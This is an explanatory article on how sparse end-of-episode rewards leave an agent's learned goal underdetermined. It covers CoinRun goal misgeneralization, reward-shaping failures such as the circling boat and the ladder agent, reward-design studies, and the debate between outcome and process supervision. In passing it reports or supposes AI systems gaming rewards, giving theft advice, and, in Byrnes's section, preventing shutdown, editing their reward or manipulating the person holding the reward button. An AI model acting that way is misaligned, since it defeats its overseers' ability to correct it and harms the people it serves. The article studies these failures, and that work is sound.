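# Sparse terminal rewards and the goal an agent learns

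## A success signal at the end and the goals it leaves open

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives numbers, called the *reward*, that score how well it did. Training then adjusts the agent so that highly scored behaviour becomes more frequent. Designers often give the reward only once, at the end of an attempt, for a success such as winning a game or writing code that passes its tests. Such a reward is easy to define and hard to dispute, but an agent can reach the same success while pursuing different goals. As long as all of these goals lead to success in training, training with this reward does not favour any one of them. The agent may then finish training with a perfect record and a goal that its designer did not intend, which becomes apparent only when circumstances change.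 Researchers disagree about the remedy, and in particular about whether extra rewards along the way would help.

### Policies, episodes and rewards

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. In modern work it is usually a neural network that takes in the agent's observations, such as the pixels of a game screen, and outputs a probability for each possible next action. An *episode* is one attempt at the task from start to finish, after which the environment resets. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, and the goal of training is a policy whose average return is as high as possible. Most set-ups also multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay, so a reward $r$ after $T$ steps counts as about $\gamma^T r$.

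A *terminal* reward is given once, at the end of an episode, for success. It is the extreme case of a *sparse* reward, which arrives rarely. A *dense* reward arrives at many steps, as when a game gives a point for every metre of progress. With a terminal reward, the return of a successful episode is $\gamma^T r$ and that of a failed one is 0. The agent may have taken several hundred actions, but the return reflects only whether they ended in success and, if so, how long they took.

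Roughly, learning algorithms make an action more probable when the return, or total reward, was better than expected and less probable when it was worse. Two policies that act identically in every training situation but differently elsewhere earn the same return in training, so the reward cannot determine which one the algorithm learns. That depends on *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) points out that it also depends partly on chance, since a network starts training from random numbers.

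Shah and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind, define a goal by behaviour, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system by treating it as if it had aims. On their definition, a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view that behaviour as doing a certain task well there. This doesn't imply that the network represents the goal internally, let alone desires it. The same behaviour can be consistent with many goals, and a goal that fits the behaviour in one setting may not fit it in another. "The agent learned to go right" therefore means roughly that, in the situations where people watched the agent, its behaviour made sense as competent travel to the right.

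### The CoinRun experiment

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen before. A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, and a collision kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward, and the episode ends when the character dies, takes the coin or has used up 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a random seed (procedural generation), so new levels are practically unlimited. A large supply is needed because agents with a small network overfitted substantially on fewer than 4,000 training levels, doing clearly better on those levels than on new ones. Some of the gap remained even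 at 16,000 training levels.

All this variety was in the route to the coin, which was always at the far end. The coin's fixed position did not matter for the question Cobbe and colleagues were asking.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. Agents received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. In every training level, the coin lay next to a wall at the right-hand end, and reaching it ended the episode. According to Cobbe and colleagues, an optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, the coin was worth about 9.5 at the start of a 50-step level and about 6.1 at the start of a 500-step level, so agents were rewarded for speed as well as survival. After training, they competently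 reached the end of levels like these.

For the test, the researchers put the coin at a random accessible spot in each level. They kept the reward function the same and did not train the agents further. The agents still got past the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level. Agents trained with different random seeds behaved the same way.

An agent can fail in a new situation because its skills no longer work. For example, an agent that memorized a sequence of jumps may fall into a pit when the platforms are moved. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability generalization. In *goal misgeneralization*, which they observed in their own test levels, the agent still acts competently in the new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. They consider this potentially the more dangerous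 failure, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent agent causes accidents.

"Appears to pursue" is a loose phrase, and the authors offer a way to tighten it. Take the path τ that an agent followed and calculate how probable the path would be in two cases. In one, something produced it in pursuit of a goal, drawn from a list of candidate rewards $R$ with prior weights $\eta(R)$. In the other, a plain rule without any goal produced it, drawn from a list of rules $d$ with weights of their own:

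$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Under this definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new situations is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its paths. The researchers checked the definition on paths they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led reliably to the goal's old location got a probability of 0.9999 of coming from a goal-directed agent. Paths that wandered at random got 0.07, unless they happened to hit a memorized route. The definition therefore sorts clear cases correctly, but the researchers concede that the sums quickly become intractable in large environments, and for CoinRun the case for a particular goal rests on experiments.

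### Direction, wall or coin

An agent that runs past the coin could have learned more than one wrong goal. In the training levels, the coin, the right-hand end and a tall wall were all in the same place, so the agent might have been heading right or heading for the wall. To tell these goals apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

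A *proxy goal* is one that earns about the same reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behavior in some new situations. In a forum post on the same project, Koch, Langosco and colleagues describe "go right" as an action-space proxy, because it corresponds to a pattern in the agent's own movements and not to any simple feature of the picture, such as a yellow coin.

The second part of the experiment examined the network's own estimates of reward. The researchers trained the agent with proximal policy optimization, which gives its network two outputs, an actor (the policy) and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward is still to come from the current screen, and the algorithm uses that prediction to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Langosco and colleagues fed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with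 and without a coin in view. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference at any stage.

They also traced which pixels the critic's output was most sensitive to, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of images with and without a coin, and they treat it that way, because sensitivity maps don't rule out that the coin mattered somewhat.

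The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxies for the reward. In a typical episode with a permeable wall, the critic's prediction peaked when the character stood just left of the wall, but the actor then moved the character through the wall and the prediction fell. Training could not expose this difference because no training episode went beyond the wall, and to the left of it, moving right and approaching the wall were the same thing. The proxies could therefore differ even though the actor and critic shared an image-processing network and learned from the same reward for the same coin, and the actor learned from the critic's estimates. This means a researcher cannot infer an agent's goal from its critic. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor might pursue a wrong goal even if the critic had learned to predict the true reward perfectly.

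The usual summary of this experiment, that the agent learned to go right and ignored the coin, is a little too strong. An agent that ignored the coin would still bump into it sometimes, because the coin often lies on the way to the right. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would pick up the coin if it couldn't see it. Their real agent missed the coin less often than that baseline, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behaviour.

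Two replications bear on the point. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, averaged over ten training runs, and then tested the agent on levels where the coin really was invisible. It earned nearly the same reward as with a visible coin, which suggests that in their version every coin was an accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a retrained agent on 50,000 levels with random coins and found that it took the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that did nothing but switch at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right managed 55.50%. The authors think it plausible that the difference of 3.63 points comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Their baseline cannot confirm this, since it lacks that skill and also lacks any response to coins.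 Their recordings are more telling: in one, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. (Several of these authors work for Aligned AI, a company whose proprietary algorithm the paper presents as the cure, so a poor result for the standard agent suits them. It does agree with what the other two groups saw.)

The three experiments suggest that the coin had little or no influence, probably depending on details of the training. They also show that success rate can be a misleading way to evaluate agents, since an agent that was not looking for coins still collected one in 59% of the levels.

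### Goals that fit the training reward

At least four goals would have served the agent equally well in training. They come apart only in levels that training did not contain.

| Goal | Training levels | Coin moved to mid-level | End wall made permeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the coin | Full reward | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin; the wall is irrelevant |
| Go right | Full reward | Runs past the coin | Continues through the wall |
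| Reach the wall | Full reward | Runs past the coin to the wall | Stays at the wall or returns to it |
| Obtain the reward signal | Full reward | Goes to the coin, as long as the coin is what pays | As for fetching the coin |

The bottom row differs from the top row only when the agent can get the reward in some other way, which is impossible in CoinRun but sometimes possible in a language model's training.

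Why could more practice on the same levels not sort this out? Write $R$ for the actual reward, 10 for the coin, and $R'$ for an imaginary one that pays 10 for reaching the right-hand end. In every training level the two events coincide. So $R$ and $R'$ pay the same amount in every episode, including the failed ones, in which both pay nothing. Any algorithm that learns from observations and rewards would then make exactly the same adjustments under $R'$ as under $R$, after a thousand levels or after a hundred million. This is *underdetermination*: the training reward is consistent with more than one goal, and the amount of training does not change that. (For a goal such as steady rightward movement the match is looser. A reward for each step to the right would differ from $R$ along the way, but the policies that do best under it are nearly the same on these levels, and that is enough.)

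Armstrong and colleagues put the resulting condition compactly. Let $E$ be the training levels, $E'$ the new ones, π the agent's policy, and $\pi^R$ and $\pi^{R'}$ the policies that do best under each reward. Goal misgeneralization means that there is some $R'$ for which

$$\pi \approx \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ on } E, \qquad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ on } E'.$$

The agent behaves like a pursuer of $R'$ everywhere, and in training that happens to be what a pursuer of $R$ would do too.

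The difficulty can arise even without games or neural networks, as a toy case from Shah and colleagues shows. An assistant learns from Alice's past bookings how she weighs a flight's cost, its number of stops and whether any of it is at night. It scores each flight by a weighted sum and searches for weights that put the flights Alice chose at the top. Her true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for night travel, so she dislikes all three. In both past bookings, she took a non-stop night flight, and every alternative had a stop. For example, she chose a non-stop night flight at a cost of 7 over a daytime flight with one stop at a cost of 8. Her true weights score these −10 and −13. The weights +1, −5 and +2, which would describe someone who enjoys expensive night flights, score them 9 and 3. Both sets of weights rank her chosen flight first in both bookings. If the assistant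 settles on the wrong set, it chooses correctly until it meets a list of flights where cost and night travel decide the choice, and then it books the worst one for her.

Underdetermination makes a wrong goal possible but not necessarily likely, since the assistant might equally have found Alice's true weights and the CoinRun agent might have learned to fetch coins. Langosco and colleagues list two conditions that goal misgeneralization requires: training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. They consider both conditions weak, because almost every realistic task meets them, and they expect inductive bias to largely determine which goal the agent learns. It may favor a proxy whose features the network learns more easily, or one that is denser than the intended goal. In CoinRun, an agent can succeed at going right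 on almost every step but can take a coin only once. That would explain the CoinRun result, but only after the fact, and Langosco and colleagues leave the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn to future work.

### A correct reward and a faulty one

CoinRun's reward was correct. The agent received it only for getting the coin, both in training and on the test levels, and the agent scored badly on the test levels. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, stress that this distinguishes goal misgeneralization from the better-known problem of *specification gaming*, or reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a poor choice of reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended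 outcome. They give the mythical example of King Midas, who was granted his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, which meant that his food turned to gold too.

A change to CoinRun shows the difference between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. Suppose the designers had rewarded distance covered to the right, believing this would bring the character to the coin. An agent that ran past a coin in mid-level would then earn a high reward, which would be specification gaming. A recording of this agent could look exactly like a recording of the real one, but their scores would differ. Langosco and colleagues use the same test: unintended behaviour scores highly when the reward is faulty and poorly when the goal has misgeneralized.

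Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the one designers want, the one they write down, and the one that best describes what the system does. Specification gaming arises from a gap between the intended and written objectives, which many writers call outer misalignment. Goal misgeneralization arises from a gap between the written objective and what the system does, called inner misalignment. A designer who finds the first kind of gap can correct the reward. In CoinRun the reward contained no error to correct, though a designer might still add something to it.

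The line between goal misgeneralization and a faulty reward is clear in a game, where anyone can look up what the reward would have been. It can blur when the reward comes from human judgement. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on people's preferences between answers to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. Asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Perhaps its training had consisted almost entirely of innocent questions, on which "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it does harm" earn the same reward. That would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who compared the answers had instructions to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer had they seen it, in which case the reward would be at fault. Shah and colleagues asked one of InstructGPT's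 authors, who guessed that the judges had probably been divided on such questions, and they left the case undecided.

### Three views of the remedy

Some argue that designers should reward only the outcome, because an agent can pursue any additional reward at the outcome's expense. Others hold that a single reward at the end carries too little information about how an agent should succeed, so designers should also reward intermediate steps. A third group focuses on the training situations instead of the rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the problem to training in which situations that separate the proxy from the true goal are so rare that pursuing the wrong one is approximately optimal. The remedy would then be to supply such situations. Langosco and colleagues did this with marked effect by placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training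 levels.

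## The view that only the outcome should be rewarded

The case for rewarding only the outcome starts from advice in the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*. In the 2018 edition, they write that a designer uses the reward to tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) quotes this line and adds that designers seldom follow it. One reason for the advice, given in the 1998 edition and quoted in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), is that an agent rewarded for subgoals might find a way to reach them without reaching the real goal.

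Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, points out that a designer can write down a chess player's preferences exactly, as 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for every other. The player cares about keeping the queen only as far as it helps to win, and the agent has to learn for itself when it does. If the designer tries to help by adding 0.2 for every piece the agent captures, an agent that captures ten pieces and loses earns −1 + 2 = 1, as much as one that wins without capturing anything.

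Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, recommends asking what the rewards of an episode add up to. If the agent gets 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, its average return is simply its probability of winning. With a bonus $b$ for each of $N$ captures, the average return becomes

$$P(\text{win}) + b\,\mathbb{E}[N].$$

Training increases the sum of the rewards for winning and for captures, so a policy that wins less often can still score higher if its extra captures are worth more than the lost wins. A terminal reward rules out this trade because it has only one term.

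The advice concerns what the reward measures, not how often the agent receives it. In another of Knox's examples, an agent has to reach a goal cell on a grid in as few moves as possible. A reward of −1 for every move until the goal is dense, but it still measures the outcome because its sum depends only on the number of moves taken. A reward of 1 for every move towards the goal and 0 for any other move doesn't measure the outcome, because an agent can make the sum as large as it likes by stepping back and forth without ever reaching the goal.

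Sutton and Barto don't object to giving an agent hints. According to Knox, they would put such knowledge into the initial policy or value estimates. Booth and colleagues found an exception in Sutton and Barto's own textbook, an agent that gets a bonus for exploring. The worry about a second target also applies to language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave reward hacking as one reason for not rewarding individual reasoning steps in its language model R1.

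### Agents that collected the bonus and never finished

Designers mostly ignore the advice to reward only the outcome, because an agent that rarely succeeds by chance will rarely receive a terminal reward. Adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*, and it has a long history of unintended results.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. As Marklund and colleagues recount the case, the agent was rewarded for moving closer to the goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting reward indefinitely without arriving. Circling yields a net reward only if the penalty for moving away is smaller than the reward for moving closer. The natural correction is to make the penalty per metre equal to the reward per metre, so that a full circle adds up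 to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that were not potential-based, meaning that they were not computed from differences in a score assigned to states.

The most famous case is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most people try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress around it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.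 Krakovna and colleagues do not blame the learning algorithm for such specification gaming, and here the algorithm did find more points than the course itself offered.

Marklund and colleagues list OpenAI's boat-racing agent among cases where designers wrote rewards for means into the reward function. OpenAI, though, used the game's own score without adding any rewards, and assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. The case is evidence against rewarding intermediate events, but it also shows that a designer can reward them unintentionally.

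It is also not obvious how the reward should have been corrected. OpenAI reported no fix and only suggested research into imitating human players, adding human feedback, or inferring from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish. Steven Byrnes, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), mentions two ordinary fixes, removing the targets or adding waypoints to the reward. The waypoints would be another intermediate reward. A follower of Sutton and Barto would reward only crossing the finish line and accept that the boat might take much longer to learn to get there.

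A bonus can also mislead an agent when it is learned rather than written by hand. Marklund and colleagues discuss agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on Atari games, with reward functions learned from people's preferences and demonstrations. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned function gave reward for reaching the top of the ladder, presumably because people had judged this to be good progress, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, another agent walked left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding, which earned reward from the learned function but no points in the game.

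### How small a bonus is small enough

An agent can fail to go on to the real goal even when the goal's reward is twenty times that of the step before it. Van Roy's lecture includes a small example of this, taken from his work with Marklund and Infanger. Shaping therefore cannot be defended just by saying that these designers made their bonuses too large.

There are three states. The agent spends most of its time in a *common* state, which gives no reward. From there, the action "move" takes it to an *instrumental* state with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. The instrumental state gives a reward of −1 per step, and "move" leads from it to the *terminal goal*, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the common state. Despite the name "terminal goal", the process runs forever, and the agent's score is its average reward per step. The other action,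 "stay", keeps the agent in the common or the instrumental state.

One round trip takes $1/\varepsilon$ steps in the common state, on average, plus one in each of the others. It earns $M-1$. An agent that always moves therefore averages

$$\frac{M-1}{1/\varepsilon+2}=\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

per step, which is the best possible. The worst possible is −1, for an agent that moves to the instrumental state and stays there.

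Now let the designer mistake the instrumental state for something good in itself and pay $b$ there instead of charging 1. Staying put then earns $b$ per step, while the round trip earns $M+b$ over the same number of steps as before. For a positive $b$, staying wins if

$$b>\frac{\varepsilon(M+b)}{1+2\varepsilon}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad b>\frac{\varepsilon M}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

Van Roy takes $b=M/20$ and says that for small ε and large $M$ the agent will remain at the instrumental state. How small does ε have to be? The inequality puts the limit at 1/19. At ε = 1/15, the value that the lecture uses in a diagram of the same example, a bonus of $M/20$ is still harmless and the designer would need to pay more than $M/16$ to trap the agent. With $M=20$, the two sides of the limit look like this:

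| Average reward per step | ε = 1/15 | ε = 1/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Round trips, true reward | 1.12 | 0.37 |
| Round trips, with a bonus of 1 | 1.24 | 0.40 |
| Staying at the instrumental state, true reward | −1 | −1 |
| Staying at the instrumental state, with a bonus of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best policy with the bonus | Round trips | Staying |

The safe size of a bonus depends on how often the agent can reach the real goal as well as on the size of the goal's reward. At ε = 1/1000, a bonus of 0.02 is already too large for a goal reward of 20. This makes careful reward shaping difficult, because designers most want bonuses where success is rare, which is also where the margin for error is smallest.

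Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version for the same three states. The *value* of a state is roughly how much more reward than average an agent can expect from there on if it acts as well as possible. Suppose the designer's reward mixes the true reward with this value, and the value's share is β. However small β is, as long as it stays above some fixed minimum, the policy with the highest mixed reward earns −1 per step when $M$ is large enough and ε is small enough.

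Their second result explains the behavior of the agent on the ladder. A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short clips, ask which they prefer, and fit rewards as if people had judged only what happened within each clip. But people also look ahead, and prefer the clip that leaves the agent in a more promising position. If they do this and each clip is a single move, the learned reward equals the value, up to a constant. In the three-state example, the agent then stays at the instrumental state for any ε below 1, provided that $M$ exceeds $(1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2)/(1-\varepsilon^2)$. At ε = 1/15 this threshold is about 1.08, so almost any goal worth reaching would meet it.

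It is less certain how far this carries over to real tasks. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever an agent cannot often revisit high-reward states but can easily stay in states that lead to them. They give the example of an imaginary AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that gets reward whenever a patient briefly resists a compulsion. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist gets the most reward by repeating short exercises forever. However, they have no theorem beyond the three-state example, and they concede that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. The problem also depends on the agent being able to collect the bonus at every step. If the designer gave it once per round trip and kept subtracting 1 for each further step of waiting, the agent would no longer benefit from staying. The example proves that small bonuses can be harmful,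 but not that every intermediate reward is.

### How people design rewards

A careful designer could avoid all this by working out the best policy under a proposed reward, but two lines of research suggest that designers rarely do.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight sanity checks for reward functions to published research on self-driving cars and found "near-universal flaws". One check compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Everyone would prefer the parked car. But if the reward function adds 1 for each stretch of progress and subtracts 1 for a crash, a car that covers four stretches before crashing scores 3, while the parked car scores 0. Of the nine reward functions documented well enough for this check, seven scored the crash higher, according to Knox's summary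 of the results.

The review covered 19 papers, 13 of which used shaping, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or away from other vehicles. The team reconstructed the rewards of eight of these in full, which usually required correspondence with the researchers. None of the eight papers explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward, and none used a recognized method for making shaping safe. Only two acknowledged that they were shaping.

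However, not every fault in these rewards comes from shaping. One of the two functions that pass the crash test is for cars crossing an intersection. It gives 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step. Ignoring the small time penalty, trying to cross has a higher expected reward than staying put whenever the chance of a collision is below one in eleven. No reasonable driver would accept that risk. The crossing reward and the collision penalty both measure outcomes, so a designer who follows Sutton and Barto still has to decide how much each outcome is worth. Designers of chess rewards don't have to do this because only winning and losing matter.

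Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design rewards. The participants came from four American research universities and were mostly doctoral students. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and the rewards for four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Those whose agents finished in the top ten would get $10 on top of their $40.

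All the available algorithms could learn from the plain outcome reward, which is 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, but 97% of the participants shaped their rewards. The researchers checked each submitted reward by computing the best policy under it and comparing that policy's performance with that of the best policy under the plain reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submissions passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% passed, so 53% of the participants had submitted a reward that failed to describe the task.

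One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, the best situation, and −1 for being both, the worst. Not being thirsty seemed better than not being hungry, so "only hungry" got 0.3 and "only thirsty" got −0.35. This is a sensible ranking of situations, but an agent adds up rewards over time. Under these numbers, it does best to stand at the water and drink forever, earning 0.3 a step, because a trip to the food risks the penalty for being hungry and thirsty on the way back. About 83% of participants ranked situations in this way, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

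Many participants also tuned their rewards too closely to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked for adjacent corners, 15 had discarded a reward that did far better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and kept one that scored 1,031. In a separate test of 107 rewards, the plain outcome reward did best with two of the four algorithms, and other rewards did better with the other two.

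The study is limited to one toy task and an hour's work, and it defines "expert" generously. Its design also favours the outcome reward, which could hardly fail because it was the standard of correctness. Almost all participants added shaping, so there was no comparison group that used the outcome reward alone. The study does show that people with training add bonuses when they don't need them, and that about half get the bonuses wrong on a grid of at most 36 cells. Knox recommends writing an outcome reward first, keeping any shaping in a separate function, and plotting both returns during training, so that it is immediately visible when an agent gains on one and loses on the other.

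### Waiting until the outcome is certain

Outside games, someone has to measure the outcome. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton discuss how to do this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a chapter that Byrnes quotes at length. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience. The agents' rewards would be based on "grounded" signals, which are measurable quantities in the world such as profit, exam results or energy consumption. If a user asks for help learning Spanish, the reward could be the user's exam results. If the user wants to get fitter, it could combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the reward accordingly.

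An exam result is close to the outcome the user wants, but steps taken are a means to fitness, so even Sutton's proposal partly rewards how the user reaches the goal. Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, also criticizes the measurement. An agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise endlessly and preventing anyone from switching the agent off.

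In an exchange with a reader of his essay, Byrnes suggested a way to make the reward signal harder to game. People would have a button that issues the reward, and they would be told not to press it until they were sure they wouldn't regret it. If an agent proposed a plan that sounded good and flattered the person reading it, that person would wait to see whether the plan worked before pressing the button. In a variant, people could also undo whatever the agent learned from a reward they later regretted. In his example, someone gives an AI system $100,000 and promises to press the button if they can eventually withdraw $1 billion from the same account. After the withdrawal, they wait another year and investigate whether the system broke the law or did anything else they consider objectionable, by whatever definition they choose.

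This scheme is the most extreme version of the outcome-only view. It removes every intermediate reward and delays the final one until most tricks would have been discovered. The reward is therefore extremely sparse, with one press of a button for what may be years of work. Byrnes accepts that the scheme would work only for an agent that can learn from such rewards. He expects researchers to solve this capability problem on the way to human-level AI, but no current algorithm is known to learn to build a billion-dollar business from a handful of button presses.

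Byrnes does not think the scheme solves alignment. He likens it to giving someone a few doses of an addictive drug and then making further doses depend on obedience. The scheme may be enough to get an AI system to make money, because a judge can check whether the money is in the account. It won't work for alignment research, because the system would aim for work that convinces the judge, and competent people have argued for years about which work in that field is correct. It also stops working once the system can seize the button, or manipulate or threaten the person who holds it.

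The reader had two main objections. First, he argued that most of the value of automation lies in taking people out of the process, so a system that does 90% of a job and then waits for a person to grade the rest loses nearly all of that value. His second objection was that if human judgement is the only safeguard against gaming, a system can't safely be trained to go beyond what an expert can check. Replacing the expert with an automatic grader would bring back the problem of specifying what to reward.

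Byrnes's answer to both points was that judging a finished result takes much less effort than supervising the work. People can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. This answers the point about effort well, at least where one late verdict can cover a whole project. It answers the point about grading when the quality of the result eventually becomes apparent to the customer, as with a dry head or a bank balance. Waiting longer doesn't help the judge if a flaw never becomes apparent. Byrnes and the reader did not agree on how many valuable tasks have results that customers can eventually judge. The reader thought that in many fields checking a solution is much easier than finding one, and was more hopeful than Byrnes that this would extend to alignment research.

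### Safer to maximize

People who want to reward intermediate steps, or to vary the training situations, can accept nearly all of this. In the cases of the bicycle, the boat and the ladder, the wrong behaviour earned more reward than the right behaviour, and rewarding only the outcome would have made the right behaviour earn more. The three-state example and the check on participants' rewards also compare the policy that earns the most reward with the policy the designer wanted. These examples are good evidence that an outcome reward is safer to maximize than a carelessly shaped one.

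But CoinRun's reward already depended only on the outcome, with no intermediate bonus to exploit, and the agent still ran past the coin. Byrnes attributes the danger in such cases to timing. In his account, an agent that plans ahead judges its plans by its critic, the learned estimate of future reward. The real reward corrects that estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself elsewhere or edit the reward. Delaying the reward until people are certain of the result makes it more accurate, but two agents with different goals and the same result would still receive the same reward.

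## The view that intermediate steps should be rewarded

A reward given only for the result is the same however the agent reaches it. Suppose a simulated two-legged robot is rewarded only for climbing a mountain 15 kilometres to the east. It could earn the reward by walking there, or by exploiting a fault in the physics simulator that flings it across the landscape. If the designer instead scores every stride, down to the placement of the toes, the robot learns faster and has much less room to behave unexpectedly.

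For example, a task with ten steps and five options at each has 9,765,625 possible sequences. Under a terminal reward, every sequence that ends in success earns the full reward. If a reviewer approves only two options at each step, only 1,024 sequences can earn it.

On this view, the risk in a training method depends on how far the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the policy, can move the policy from what the designer intended. Purely sparse rewards are seldom dangerous in practice, because they rarely teach an agent anything without other guidance. Successful training also relies on guidance such as the rules of a game or a model's earlier training on human text, and step rewards let the designer add more.

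### Judging the work instead of the result

Stuhlmüller and Byun make the general argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), which explains why their research organization, Ought, was committed to process-based systems. They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based systems, which designers optimize as a whole for final results, to process-based systems, in which people break a task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning in each. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope in this way, because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, even though they had no record of similar telescopes to go by.

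Most systems fall between the two ends. An AI adviser on business decisions could learn from the returns on past decisions, or from what a well-equipped supervisor thinks of each decision beforehand. It could also use predicted returns, but only to choose among decisions that the supervisor considers about equally good.

The next premise is that many important tasks have no outcomes to train on. Nobody can wait for the results of thousands of thirty-year forecasts, whereas a company can measure within minutes whether a video kept someone watching. If developers can train only on outcomes, AI will become good at holding people's attention well before it becomes good at policy or alignment research. Supervising the process could solve this problem, which Byrnes's delayed reward button doesn't address. But it requires people to split long tasks into short steps that make sense on their own,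 which Ought calls the fundamental problem. Ought admits that the essay's example, a procedure for deciding whether to take iron supplements, is "far from a great process".

Gaming is another concern. Designers can't write down an objective like "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so they reward measurements that don't fully separate what is good from what seems good. If tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions is the easier way to raise the measurement, a capable enough system will eventually do that. Ought argues that people might avoid this failure if they understood the role of every component and had good reason to expect the component to fill it. This requires much more than a bonus for each step. The circling bicycle was also rewarded at each step, but nobody judged whether the step made sense.

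The last premise is lock-in. Developers can nearly always improve a given metric by optimizing all the components together, but afterwards the components no longer do what their names suggest, and the change is hard to reverse. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero has a network that looks like a model of the game, but training adjusts it only to help predict rewarding moves, so it need not represent anything a person would recognize. Ought imagines that an advanced process-based system could resist this change because one part of it would reject any update that left a component without a clear role. In their essay, Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that this tendency is weaker than the one toward outcome-based training, and that structured systems for vision and language had already lost to end-to-end training. They therefore wanted developers to gain experience with process-based training early,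 so that it would be a realistic option when outcome-based systems began causing trouble.

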